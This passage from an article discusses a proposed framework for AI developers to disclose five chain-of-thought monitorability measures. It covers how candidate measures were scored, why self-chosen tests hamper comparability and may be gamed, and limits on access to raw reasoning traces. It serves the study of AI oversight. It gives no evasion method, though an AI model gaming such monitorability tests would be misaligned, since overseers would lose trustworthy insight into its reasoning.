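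The full set looks feasible because each of the five has been reported by someone, though no developer reports them all. The selection is less rigorous than it may appear. In their original paper, Davies and Oliver Guest scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as how informative each was and how easily a third party could verify it. One author assigned the scores, the other reviewed them, and they then consulted about ten researchers.

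The framework also lets developers choose their own tests. Davies and Bearman want this to leave room for better methods and make the tests harder to game, but two companies could publish all five figures and the results could still not be comparable. Shared tests would fix that, and they could build on OpenAI's monitorability datasets, most of which it has released, and METR's independent benchmark, SHUSHCAST.

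Developers will probably resist access more than any other disclosure, because competitors can train models on raw CoTs and Anthropic considers architectural details especially likely to leak. Davies and Bearman therefore limit it to governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. They would like these evaluators to repeat the audit, because nearly everything now known about the monitorability of the leading models comes from the companies that sell them.
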